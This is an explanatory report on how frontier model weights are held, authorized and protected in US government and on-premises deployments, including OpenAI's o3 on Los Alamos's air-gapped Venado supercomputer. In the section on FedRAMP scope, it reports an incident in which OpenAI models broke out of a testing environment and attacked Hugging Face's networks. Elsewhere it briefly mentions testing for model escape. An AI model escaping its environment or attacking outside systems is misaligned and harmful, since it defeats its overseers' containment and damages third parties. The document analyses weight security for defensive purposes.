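# Deploying frontier model weights into government and on-premises environments

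## What model weights are and the ways a government can get to use them

A trained AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers called weights. The developer produces these numbers through training, and ordinary software then combines them with a user's input to compute a reply. Companies that develop the most capable current models, known as frontier models, have mostly kept the weights on machines they control and sold access over the internet. Governments want to use the same models on material that is not allowed to leave their own networks, so developers have placed copies on classified networks, in national clouds and in facilities that the customer operates.

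Three things are easily confused in these deals: who holds a copy of the weights (custody), who can change or stop the running model, and who is responsible for theft or misuse. These fall to different parties more often than one might expect. For example, a ministry can keep the machine on its own premises without being able to read the weights on it, and a developer that owns all the rights to a model may have no way to switch it off.

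### Weights as a file

The file's size is roughly the number of weights (also called parameters) multiplied by the bytes each one takes up. Developers of closed models rarely publish that number, so an openly published model is a better example. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its model card lists the storage format as four bits, or half a byte, per weight. That comes to 1.4 terabytes. The actual download is slightly larger, at 1.56 terabytes according to Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, probably because four-bit formats also store scaling factors and some parts of a model stay at higher precision.

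A file of that size fits on one portable drive, and a one-gigabit office connection could transfer it out of the building in about three and a half hours. Its size still helps the defender a little. In *Securing Artificial Intelligence Model Weights* (2024), the usual starting point on this subject, the US research organisation RAND assumed that a transfer of terabytes is easier to notice or block than a smaller theft. The model's architecture, the plan of the network that the weights fit into, is small enough for an engineer to memorise and take out of the building.

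RAND concentrated on weights because they hold the results of almost all the expensive work that goes into a model. Training takes huge amounts of data and computing power; RAND cites estimates of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. Someone who steals the weights avoids that expense. According to RAND, the thief would then need only the model's architecture, which can possibly be worked out from the structure of the weights, and enough computing power to run the model, which at the time of the report cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words).

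Serving software, the program that loads the weights and answers requests, is hardly an obstacle because good versions are free to download. According to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026), when Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a successor to K3, in November 2026, Huawei announced support for it on its own chips through two such programs, vLLM and SGLang. A closed model with an unusual design would take more engineering, but developers are not the only ones with competent engineers. Hardware is the larger expense. The one Dell machine that K3's model card lists as compatible is a data-centre server with Nvidia's B300 chips, which most hobbyists could not afford but a company or an intelligence service could.

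*CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) points out that after a theft, a competitor can reuse, retrain or sell the model at negligible extra cost. The stolen copy also lacks the safety stack (the filters, classifiers and monitoring that the developer runs around the model). The developer cannot recall or patch the copy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) compares the danger to that of openly published weights, potentially with none of the mitigations, and adds that thieves lack a legitimate developer's reputational, legal and commercial reasons for care.

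The same report found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND had earlier counted at least one and arguably two irreversible leaks of a model that was among the best of its time, and cited press coverage of leaks from Meta and the French company Mistral. The two counts presumably differ because a person with legitimate access can leak weights without a break-in, a risk that matters a good deal once a customer's staff have access too. The lack of publicly confirmed thefts is also weaker evidence of security than it looks, since many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of attacks by well-resourced states that they knew of had never become public.

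### The custom of withholding weights

Developers of closed frontier models therefore generally do not give customers the weights. OpenAI said in a statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* that it offers outsiders access to its most capable models over an interface "so the model weights, source code, and other sensitive information remain controlled."

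Developers keep weights private by custom, for commercial and security reasons, and no law requires it. For many of these companies the trained model is the whole product, and they worry that somebody will steal it and use it without limits. Some developers do publish weights. Moonshot releases its best ones, and OpenAI has released those of some of its models. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) quotes OpenAI's geopolitical argument that American open models spread "democratic AI rails." Security commitments also vary. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers have committed to protecting weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public commitment.

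The word "custom" may slightly overstate how free the companies are. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, July 2026) reported that the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Permission to use a model is different from possession of its weights, but a government that controls that permission has leverage over who holds the weights.

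The pressure against the custom comes mostly from concerns about data. Customers who use a developer's service have to send it their prompts, which may be the most sensitive information they own. *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026) describes a dispute between the two companies over "zero data retention", the promise to keep no customer data, and a drift of businesses towards open models that they can run themselves. A promise of deletion doesn't help a government agency with secret files, because the agency is not allowed to send them to an outside service. People disagree about whether the arrangements that developers have made for such agencies weaken the custom.

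### Six arrangements, in order of decreasing developer control

Each arrangement involves up to three parties: the developer, which trained the model; the host, which runs the hardware; and the customer, which uses the model. One organisation may fill two of these roles. The table shows the usual case, but a contract or an unusual design can change any entry.

| Arrangement | Who can make a usable copy of the weights | Who can update the model | Who can see prompts | Who can stop the service |
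|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | Developer; possibly the owner of rented hardware | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Copy in a commercial cloud | Developer; cloud company, unless the design prevents it | Developer, through the cloud company | Cloud company, unless the design prevents it; developer if the contract allows | Developer or cloud company |
| Copy in a government cloud region | Developer; the region's administrators, unless the design prevents it | Cloud company, with versions from the developer | Customer; the region's administrators, unless the design prevents it | Cloud company or government; developer only through its contract if the region has no outside connection |
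| Encrypted weights on customer-owned hardware | Developer; customer only by defeating the protection | Customer installs versions from the developer | Customer | Customer; developer too, if the model needs fresh keys from it |
| Readable weights on customer-run hardware | Developer and customer | Customer, who can also alter the model | Customer | Customer |
| Openly published weights | Anyone | Anyone, for their own copy | Whoever runs the copy | Whoever runs the copy |

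**The developer's own service** is the ordinary case, in which the customer sends text and gets text back. Developers rent much of their hardware from cloud companies, and Jain and colleagues describe how this leaves the developer in charge of the software but without physical control of the servers and the wiring between them. A person with physical access to those machines could in principle get at the weights without touching the developer's software. This arrangement, the first row of the table, is therefore not perfectly secure, and it is a mistake to judge the others as if it were.

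**A copy in a commercial cloud** looks almost the same to the customer. Amazon Bedrock, a service of Amazon's cloud business AWS, offers models from several developers through one interface. OpenAI put its frontier models there less than six months before December 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). The customer deals with Amazon, which runs the machines, and the developer must also rely on Amazon to keep its weights safe. Either Amazon or the developer can withdraw the model.

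**A government cloud region** is a group of data centres that a cloud company sets apart for government users. Regions used for secret work are air-gapped, meaning they are separated from the internet and every less trusted network. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a proposed set of security requirements, defines "air gap" strictly and allows no external network connections.

An air gap blocks remote access by the developer as well as by attackers, so the developer's engineers cannot fix a fault, read the monitoring logs or shut the model down from their own offices. Someone has to carry each new version across the gap, and a host-side administrator has to install it. These administrators are employees of the host or the customer with privileged access to the machines, and much of the security of the weights depends on them. The developer can still decline to supply the next version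 or invoke its contract, but invoking a contract is slower than shutting the model down remotely.

A sovereign cloud is a cloud service that runs under one country's legal and operational control. It appeals to governments that do not want a foreign company, or the courts in that company's home country, to have power over their data. It may or may not have an air gap.

The newest offering falls between a cloud region and a customer's own machine room. On December 2, Amazon announced in *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations expand* (2026) that customers can run Anthropic's Claude models inside their own data centres through AWS AI Factories. Wheatley (2026) observed in *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* that the most advanced models had until then run in the cloud. OpenAI's models are also coming to AWS AI Factories,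 according to Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026).

Although the system is on the customer's premises, AWS installs, operates and maintains it, much like a private region of its cloud. Accounts differ on who provides the machines. Wheatley says the customer supplies "the physical data center hardware", whereas EconoTimes' *AWS and Anthropic Offer On-Site Claude to Enterprise Customers* (2026) reports that the customer supplies space and electricity and AWS brings the equipment. The second version fits better with Wheatley's description of customers contributing facilities, power and network connections. AWS also promises "zero operator access", meaning that neither it nor Anthropic can see what the customer types. That promise and the system's location don't show whether the customer's staff could get at Anthropic's weights.

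**Encrypted weights on customer-owned hardware** are meant to let a customer run a model on its own machines without being able to read the weights. This relies on confidential computing, in which hardware features keep data encrypted or isolated even while in use, so that the machine's own administrator cannot read it. Google's Gemini on customer-owned hardware is the leading example. The customer can copy the encrypted file, but the copies are useless without the key. The specialists consulted for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among the field's tasks and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth, which suggests that they regard the problem as unfinished.

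**Readable weights on customer-run hardware** let the customer retrain the model, remove its refusals or make a second copy. The developer must rely on the contract and the customer's own security. RAND listed on-premises deployment, which it defined as a separate organisation running the model independently, among the environments in which a model needs protection. OpenAI's o3 on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, comes closest to this arrangement.

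**Openly published weights** raise no question of custody, because anyone can download them. RAND excluded such models from its analysis because there is no value in guarding one copy. A government can move the weights behind its air gap, train them further on classified data and use them without involving a vendor. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* emphasises this advantage. Anyone who holds K3 can also keep using it instead of switching to Moonshot's improved K3.1 Pro, which, according to Kimi, is K3 with further training.

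The licence is the developer's only remaining means of control. Willison notes that K3's licence requires a separate agreement from firms that sell access to models and have revenue above $20 million in twelve months, which would not affect a defence ministry. A government that chooses this independence gives up some capability. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that since January 2026 the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average.

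By this standard, the first three arrangements follow the custom, because the customer never has the weights. Encrypted delivery follows it only as long as nobody breaks the encryption.

### RAND's five security levels

None of these arrangements is safe or unsafe in itself. A badly run commercial cloud could lose weights that a well-guarded laboratory would keep. To compare them one needs a measure of protection that does not depend on who owns the building, and the common one is RAND's scale of security levels, SL1 to SL5. RAND defined each level by the attacker that a system can probably stop:

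- SL1: amateurs, including hobbyist hackers and untargeted mass attacks.
- SL2: professional but opportunistic attackers who make a moderate effort.
- SL3: cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders such as disgruntled employees.
- SL4: most standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies, of the kind that the top states can mount more than a hundred times a year.
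- SL5: most top-priority operations by the most capable states, of which there are only a handful.

Each level includes the measures of those below it. RAND drew them up from a literature review and interviews with 32 experts, and offered them as benchmarks, stating explicitly that they are not a compliance standard. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would withstand any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community.

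The step from SL2 to SL3 matters most when weights leave the developer's premises, because SL2 does not cover insiders and each new host adds insiders whom the developer did not hire. RAND considered insiders one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2. RAND wrote its advice for developers securing their own operations, so applying it to a ministry's servers takes some interpretation.

The scale also differs from the approvals that governments issue. RAND's list for SL4 includes dozens of items, and only one of them is compliance with the High grade of FedRAMP, the US programme that assesses cloud services for federal agencies, so a cloud service can hold that approval and still fall well short of SL4.

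## How US government cloud authorizations work and what they check

Before a US agency can put its data into a hosted model, one of its officials has to formally accept the risk. That official relies mostly on earlier reviews of the cloud that hosts the model, one by FedRAMP and, for military work, a second by the Pentagon. The government designed both reviews to protect its own information on companies' computers. They also give the developer's weights some protection, since a thief would have to get past many of the same security controls, but none of the rules is designed to protect weights. One or two of these rules may even make it easier for the customer to access a copy of the weights.

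### FedRAMP certification and authorization to operate

In the FedRAMP process, a cloud company describes its service, an independent assessor tests it against a list of individual security requirements called controls, and FedRAMP reviews the result. Agencies can then reuse the evidence instead of each starting again. Most controls come from SP 800-53, a catalogue from NIST, the US standards agency.

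For years, FedRAMP's grades were Low, Moderate and High. Its 2026 rules turned them into Classes B, C and D and added a Class A for companies working toward a higher grade, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine in *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). The old names are still common.

The same rules renamed FedRAMP's approval from "authorization" to "certification" because people kept confusing it with an authorization to operate (ATO). Certification is FedRAMP's finding about a cloud service, while an ATO is an agency official's decision to run a particular system and accept the remaining risk. When OpenAI announced in April 2026 that ChatGPT Enterprise and its API had reached FedRAMP Moderate, it noted that use still depended on each agency's authorization decision.

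OpenAI got its authorization through FedRAMP 20x, the newer of two routes. It relies on measured results, whereas the older route, Rev5, relies mainly on documented plans. A company using 20x shows that it meets a set of Key Security Indicators, which FedRAMP describes as summaries of the security capabilities it expects, aligned to the NIST controls. Automated checks supply much of the evidence. The first pilot, in 2025, accepted only Low-grade services that ran on an already authorized cloud. The second, from November 2025 to March 2026, tested the Moderate grade. AI services were among the few kinds of product that could apply, and FedRAMP received 14 qualifying submissions.

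FedRAMP's newer authorization route opened to everyone in summer 2026, and FedRAMP will take no new applications for the older route, Rev5, after June 11, 2027. The newer route did not yet offer High authorization in June 2026, when FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) described the Class D pilot as still to come. A developer that wanted High then had to use Rev5 or a cloud that already had High authorization.

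Certification applies to the service, and the models offered within it can change. OpenAI's certified environment offered GPT-5.5 in April. By August, the GPT-5.6 models were available to government customers, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (2026).

The cloud company sorts its own changes into three kinds:

- Routine changes need no notice.
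- "Adaptive" changes need a notice within ten business days after the company finishes them.
- "Transformative" changes, which bring substantial new risks, need a notice 30 business days before they start and several more later.

A new model version could plausibly count as either an adaptive or a transformative change, and the company initially decides which. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the agency is informed but cannot veto the change, though its official can always withdraw the ATO.

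### The Pentagon's Impact Levels

For the Pentagon, FedRAMP is the minimum. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs much of the department's network infrastructure, adds its own requirements and grants cloud services a "provisional authorization" at a given Impact Level. DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025) has four levels:

- IL2: unclassified information that needs no special control.
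- IL4: controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is not secret but still requires safeguards.
- IL5: CUI that needs additional protection, and unclassified national security systems.
- IL6: classified information up to Secret.

The level numbers skip 1 and 3 because DISA merged those levels into levels 2 and 4 without renumbering the rest, as FedScoop reported in *DISA releases new cloud security requirement guide*.

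The steps up to IL6 change who can access the machines as well as what data they hold. From IL4 upwards, administrators must be US citizens, US nationals or "US persons", which includes permanent residents. An IL6 service must stand alone or connect only to secret networks. Azure Government Secret is one such service, and Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)* specifies that cleared US citizens operate it.

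DISA's guide defines no "IL7". Its levels stop at Secret, and it leaves missions above that to other Pentagon policies. Knox Systems' *DoD Cloud Computing SRG* (2026), which covers the December 2025 release of the requirements, also lists four levels. Pentagon officials still use the term. Andrew Mapes, a senior official in the department's AI office, talked about bringing models to "IL6 and IL7" in an interview quoted in Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI*, and the May 2026 agreements with AI and cloud companies refer to IL7 networks. The article explains IL7 only as supporting "highly restricted data". A company that advertises a model as approved for IL7 must have some approval for a top-secret system other than a provisional authorization under this guide.

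Intelligence agencies approve their own systems. Under Intelligence Community Directive 503, the head of each agency, or an official they appoint, accepts the risk of running a system. That person can consider evidence from FedRAMP or DISA but isn't bound by it, and outsiders seldom see the decision.

Unlike a cloud authorization, a facility clearance applies to the company. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The clearance lets Anthropic support classified projects but doesn't approve Claude for any particular network.

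Below Top Secret, a hosted model reaches a military user in roughly this order:

1. The program manager, whom DISA calls the mission owner, picks an Impact Level to suit the data.
2. The cloud company obtains its FedRAMP approval. DISA requires at least Moderate for ordinary systems, and High for national security systems and for classified information up to Secret.
3. The company adds the Pentagon's extra controls, and an assessor tests the whole set.
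4. DISA reviews the evidence and grants the provisional authorization, which makes the service eligible to host Pentagon work in general.
5. The mission owner's authorizing official grants an ATO for the specific system.

Only the last step lets anybody use the model on real work.

### Inherited controls, and whose approval Claude had

Very few AI developers go through all of this themselves. If a cloud company has already shown that it guards its buildings, encrypts its disks and screens its staff, a developer whose model runs there "inherits" those controls and answers only for what it adds. Knox, which sells access to a pre-approved cloud, says customers inherit 60% to 80% of the required NIST controls. That is a sales figure, but it gives an idea of how much a newcomer can skip. DISA points out that a system also inherits whatever risk remains in the cloud.

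OpenAI's compliance table shows the effect. Its own government versions of ChatGPT and the API have FedRAMP Low and Moderate authorization. OpenAI's API in AWS GovCloud, Amazon's set of cloud regions for US government work, also has High and IL5, which come with Amazon's cloud.

The earlier ChatGPT Gov worked similarly on Microsoft's cloud. Agencies installed it in their own Azure environment, which OpenAI expected to speed up their internal authorization. Nextgov/FCW reports that a government version of ChatGPT first received FedRAMP certification in January 2025, more than a year before OpenAI announced FedRAMP Moderate for its own service. The January 2025 date probably refers to ChatGPT Gov, and therefore to Microsoft's approval.

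According to the court order, the General Services Administration, which houses FedRAMP, and the Pentagon approved Claude in June 2025 for FedRAMP High and for IL4 and IL5 workloads. The order calls these the highest levels of cloud security certification for unclassified and controlled unclassified information. It does not name a cloud, but Anthropic announced that month that the approval was for Claude in Amazon Bedrock in the AWS GovCloud regions. People often cite it as Anthropic's approval instead.

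The boundary was therefore Amazon's, as were the buildings, the administrators and the machines that held the weights. AWS describes its provisional authorization as a reusable certification that shortens a mission owner's own review, and Claude benefited from this. The approval is decent evidence about how Amazon protects what customers type into Claude, but much weaker evidence about security at Anthropic's offices or on its training clusters, which did not need to handle any agency's data.

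It also didn't get Claude onto the Pentagon's AI portal. The department had planned to add Claude, but a dispute over contract terms ended the plan (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*).

### How long ChatGPT took to reach GenAI.mil

The GenAI.mil portal opened on December 9, 2025 with Google's Gemini as its only model. It serves unclassified work up to IL5, and the Pentagon intends it for more than three million staff. ChatGPT's onboarding to the portal is one of the few with public start and end dates.

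OpenAI announced the project on February 9, 2026 in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*. On June 16, Mohammed Husain, who leads delivery of OpenAI's cyber work, told a conference that the launch would come in early July, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’* (2026). ChatGPT Mil, the Pentagon version, went live on August 31, which was 203 days after the announcement and about eight weeks later than Husain had forecast. xAI's Grok went live the same day after a longer wait, since the Pentagon had signed for it around December.

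The best account of what happened in that time comes from a former defence official in Nextgov/FCW's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026), who had taken part in such tests and called the process "arduous". DISA builds the environment by finding the computing power, tracking users and their security conditions, and preparing the data the model will draw on. Meanwhile, the National Security Agency (NSA) looks for ways attackers could get into the environment or the model could get out of it. The article attributes the timing to months of security testing in general and doesn't explain the slip from July, which could have been caused by a failed test, late paperwork, a hardware shortage or an overly optimistic forecast.

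OpenAI's models were already available to federal staff through GovCloud in early June. Inheritance shortens the cloud review, so if that service had its IL5 approval by then, most of the remaining work must have concerned the application and its connection to the Pentagon's network and users.

IL5 also does not settle what users may type. *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (Military Times, 2026) reports that Navy guidance permits CUI on GenAI.mil but forbids personally identifiable and protected health information. According to the article, OpenAI says that data on the platform stays inside the government environment and does not train its commercial models. The article also reports that OpenAI promises safeguards, human judgment and accountability in high-stakes decisions, and that neither OpenAI nor Pentagon officials intend the platform's models for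 combat. None of these assurances is about the weights. The NSA's search for ways the model might escape comes closest to a check on the weights, though "escape" could equally mean that the model acts outside its permitted systems without copying itself.

### Whether the reviews protect data or weights

FedRAMP (2026) defines "federal customer data" as what an agency or its users upload, store or supply to a cloud service. Weights that a developer trained and brought to the cloud don't fit that definition. Weights retrained on agency files might fit it, at least in part, because a model can memorise some of its training data.

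In its *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026), FedRAMP tells companies to include in a review everything that is likely to handle federal customer data or affect its confidentiality, integrity or availability. A server that runs a model handles prompts, so it is in scope, and its protections also cover the copy of the weights on it. The developer's master copy is out of scope if it sits on a research cluster that no agency uses.

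In 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a testing environment and carried out an automated attack on the networks of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A person familiar with the matter told Nextgov/FCW that FedRAMP certifications apply to the listed cloud service, in this case ChatGPT Enterprise and the API. FedRAMP would not normally have assessed a testing environment without agency data. After the incident, FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, warned that developers must put serious security resources into testing new models.

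The duty to report incidents also covers only customer data. In the most serious cases, a High-grade service has 15 minutes to report an incident that affects, or probably will affect, the confidentiality or integrity of that data. FedRAMP does not require a report if someone steals model weights without affecting customer data. Many thefts would still trigger a report, because an intruder who can copy weights from a live server can probably also read the prompts there. A theft of weights from separate storage might not trigger one.

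The developer may not hear about it in either case. The rules require notice to "all affected parties", which FedRAMP defines as federal entities. A developer like Anthropic, which has a model in Amazon's cloud, would have to rely on its contract with Amazon to be notified.

DISA's controls are stricter and share the same purpose. Several would still get in a weight thief's way:

| Control in DISA's guide | How it helps to protect weights | Where the help ends |
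|---|---|---|
| Encryption of stored data | Makes a stolen disk useless if the weights were on encrypted storage | Ordinary encryption at rest does nothing for weights in the memory of a running machine |
| US-person administrators from IL4 | Narrows the pool of insiders | An eligible administrator can still copy a file |
| Approved software only, from IL4 | Makes it harder to run a thief's own tools | Standard system tools can copy files too |
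| Erasure by destroying encryption keys | Can remove old copies quickly | The mission owner controls the erasure, and the developer has to take its word |
| Records that tie actions to people, at IL5 and IL6 | Help to trace a theft afterwards | The developer sees them only if its contract provides for that |

NIST's catalogue also has a general control against exfiltration, the unauthorised removal of data, which would apply to model weights like any other file. Someone who wanted to protect weights could do a lot with these controls under the existing rules, but nothing requires them to treat weights as an asset that needs protection.

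Customer and developer interests differ most clearly over encryption. DISA wants the mission owner to have exclusive control of the keys to Pentagon data, and one reason it gives is that this limits what the cloud company's staff can reach. A developer also has to worry about the customer's staff, and DISA has no matching rule that keeps the keys to the weights away from them. If an agency hosts a model itself and stores the weights next to its own data under the same keys, a control meant to keep that data confidential also lets the agency decrypt the weights.

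Federal cloud authorizations cover less as the model moves closer to the customer. For a cloud on Pentagon premises, DISA makes the mission owner responsible for every component, including the physical hardware. FedRAMP does not apply when a company delivers software for an agency to install on its own systems and takes no part in running it. Its definition of an agency also excludes government-owned laboratories operated by contractors, such as Los Alamos. FedRAMP therefore offers the least in the two arrangements that give the customer the most access to the weights.

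Several measures that a developer would want are missing from the parts of these rules that decide scope, incident reporting and key control:

- an inventory of every copy of the weights;
- a limit on how much data can leave the machines that store them;
- hardware that hides the weights from the administrator while the model runs;
- a duty to tell the developer about a suspected theft;
- proof for the developer that the host has destroyed its copy when the contract ends.

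A developer can negotiate for all of these, and a large developer probably has the leverage to get some of them from a cloud company that wants its models. The proposed SL5 standard is designed around protecting the weights and would set much stricter requirements.

### Rules that do name model weights

The cloud reviews do not mention model weights, but a 2025 US export rule did. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which put export controls on the weights of the most capable closed models. The new administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. Even in force, the rule would have governed transfers abroad and to foreign companies, with little effect on a copy in a US agency's server room.

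Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, directs the Pentagon to develop a framework of cyber and physical security standards for the AI it acquires, explicitly including model weights. The risks it lists include insiders, tampering and theft. The law works through procurement, so a developer benefits only when the framework's terms are in the contract of whoever holds the weights. If the Pentagon holds the weights on its own hardware, there may be no contractor to bind.

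## OpenAI's o3 on the Venado supercomputer at Los Alamos

In 2025, OpenAI delivered a copy of o3, then one of its strongest models, to Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, where US scientists design and maintain nuclear weapons. The laboratory runs the model on its own air-gapped supercomputer, Venado. Few public cases come closer to a developer handing over its weights. FedRAMP and DISA did not design their cloud reviews for this kind of deployment.

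Los Alamos belongs to the Department of Energy, not the Pentagon. A contractor, Triad National Security, manages it for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department responsible for the nuclear stockpile. OpenAI developed o3, Los Alamos hosts it, and scientists at Los Alamos and its two sister laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, use it.

### From the agreement to the launch

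On January 30, 2025, OpenAI announced in *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) that it would work with Microsoft to put "o1 or another o-series model" on Venado. The o-series were OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced the same day that it would move Venado to a classified network and share it with Livermore and Sandia.

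Venado had been in operation for less than a year. It has 2,560 Nvidia chips that each combine an ordinary processor with an AI accelerator, and scientists had been using it for open research on materials, disease treatment and the power grid. The laboratory had always planned to move it to classified work. Mark Chadwick, who oversees simulation and computing there, said in a Los Alamos National Laboratory article (2025) that the move came quickly because AI was advancing so fast.

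On August 28, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado was running o3, which it called OpenAI's latest reasoning model. OpenAI had released its next-generation model, GPT-5, three weeks earlier.

The exact date Venado changed networks is unclear. Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, the fullest press account, dates the move to August. In its own August announcement, the laboratory said the move had happened "earlier this year", and in May it was already describing the move as under way. Probably the change took some months and classified work with the model began in August. Vox dates the delivery of the weights to May. If Venado was still on an open network then, o3 may have spent its first weeks in a less protected setting than the one people now associate with it.

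A hosted service would not have worked because of the data. Scientists at the three laboratories already used OpenAI's models for hundreds of applications, presumably mostly over the internet. On Venado, they study how plutonium ages and how weapons behave under stress, using records of more than 1,000 US nuclear tests. Sherwin Wu, who leads engineering for OpenAI's developer platform, said in BG2's *Inside OpenAI Enterprise*, a 2025 podcast interview, that people doing national security research can't send their questions to OpenAI's servers.

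As a compromise, a cloud company might have held the weights in a classified cloud region. But a cloud that the Pentagon has approved for secret files is not automatically suitable for nuclear weapons design information, which US law puts in a separate category called Restricted Data. The laboratory also already owned a very large computer.

### How the weights reached the machine

Wu is the best source on the delivery because Wu's company carried it out. "We literally had to bring the weights of the model physically into their supercomputer," Wu told the podcast.

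Vox's Joshua Keating, who visited Los Alamos in January 2026, eight months after the delivery, writes that an OpenAI representative arrived with armed security and carried the weights in locked metal briefcases. Keating does not give a source for this, though it presumably came from people at the laboratory. Wu's account supports the physical delivery but does not mention briefcases or guards.

OpenAI has not published the size of o3, and the use of several briefcases is weak evidence of it, since even a model as large as Kimi K3 fits on one drive. The couriers may have carried spare copies, or split the files so that nobody could run the model from a single case.

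Carrying such a valuable file by hand is fairly sensible. An attacker on the internet cannot intercept a drive in a briefcase, and armed guards know how to deal with a robbery. The trip is also short compared with the months or years the weights then spend at their destination.

The installation took more work than the journey. Wu described it as a custom job for OpenAI's developer team and its forward deployed engineers, who work inside customers' organisations. They had to get o3 running on the laboratory's chips and networking equipment. Visitors cannot bring phones or other electronics into the building, so an engineer who ran into a fault could not message a colleague in San Francisco or look up the answer.

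Microsoft's role is unclear. OpenAI named it as a partner in January, and Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* reported that the two companies would deploy the model together. The laboratory did not mention Microsoft in its January or August announcements, nor did Wu when describing the installation. One possible explanation is that OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to put a model on somebody else's machine, since Microsoft was its main supplier of computing power and had extensive rights over how it sold its models. Microsoft engineers may just as well have done some of the work without anyone mentioning it.

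The participants' public statements also leave out most of what a security specialist would ask about:

- whether OpenAI encrypted the weights for the journey, and who held the key;
- whether anything on Venado hides the weights from the laboratory's administrators;
- how many copies the laboratory made, including backups;
- which official accepted the risk of running the model;
- who would pay, or face any other penalty, if someone stole the weights.

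The second of these largely determines what kind of arrangement this is. Wu described an ordinary installation on the customer's hardware and mentioned no special protection, which suggests that a Los Alamos administrator with enough privileges could read and copy the file. This inference rests on what Wu did not mention, and OpenAI would have good reasons not to disclose its defences.

### What OpenAI could still see and do

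Wu said OpenAI knows little about what the scientists do with o3. The system records telemetry (data about its use and performance), but these data stay inside the laboratory's own systems, so OpenAI learns how the model is doing from what the laboratory chooses to tell it.

This complicates one of OpenAI's promises from January. The company said its support for nuclear security work would include "careful and selective review of use cases" and advice on AI safety from OpenAI researchers with security clearances. OpenAI's cleared staff can still review a proposed project if the laboratory describes it and discusses it with them beforehand, but the company cannot monitor traffic for misuse as it can on its own service. Once a project begins, OpenAI depends on the laboratory to report any change of purpose, unless the laboratory lets the cleared researchers read the logs on site. Neither party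 has explained which of these happens.

The air gap also prevents OpenAI from switching the model off, which would be its simplest sanction. If the company objected to something the laboratory did, it could ask the laboratory to stop, invoke its contract or refuse to supply the next model, but the laboratory could keep using o3 during the dispute.

Some of OpenAI's safeguards are included in the weights, because a model learns in training to refuse certain requests. The safety stack is separate software, which OpenAI's engineers may or may not have installed. Weapons scientists would presumably find some of the usual refusals a nuisance, since much of their work is on subjects that a public chatbot should avoid. The participants have also not said whether OpenAI loosened the model's restrictions for them.

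Although Venado is air-gapped, scientists at Livermore, near San Francisco, and at Sandia connect to it remotely, according to Wu. That fits the usual meaning of an air gap but probably not the stricter definition in the proposed SL5 standard. Sharing one machine benefits OpenAI because three laboratories can use o3 while the weights stay at one site. Ordinary users type questions and read answers without touching the weights file. The administrators are the ones who could copy it, and the Pentagon has had the same kind of problem with its clouds.

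### Updating and retiring a copy behind an air gap

Agencies got GPT-5.6 through the ChatGPT Enterprise service that they already had, as Nextgov/FCW reported, and nobody had to visit them. An air-gapped copy stays as it is until someone brings a replacement. Wu did not discuss how OpenAI updates Venado, but a delivery of this kind generally involves something like the following steps:

1. The developer encrypts the new weights and records a fingerprint of the file, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the contents.
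2. Couriers take the drives to the site and log everyone who handles them.
3. The host scans the drives for malicious software, checks the fingerprint and copies the files across the gap.
4. Engineers adapt the serving software to the host's chips and test the result.
5. The responsible official accepts the risk of the changed system.
6. The host moves its users to the new model and decides what to do with the old one.

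Step four can be the hardest because OpenAI designs new models for new hardware, and Venado's chips date from 2024. A later model might run slowly on them or need substantial rework. All this gives both parties a reason to update rarely. A flaw that OpenAI fixes for its online customers in an afternoon, such as a prompt that gets past the model's refusals, could therefore stay unfixed at Los Alamos for months. The consequences are probably milder there because only people with a security clearance can use the system.

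A model that doesn't change has some appeal to scientists, too. OpenAI regularly retires old models from its service, and nobody outside the company can then repeat an experiment that relied on one. A laboratory with its own copy can rerun an analysis years later with the same weights.

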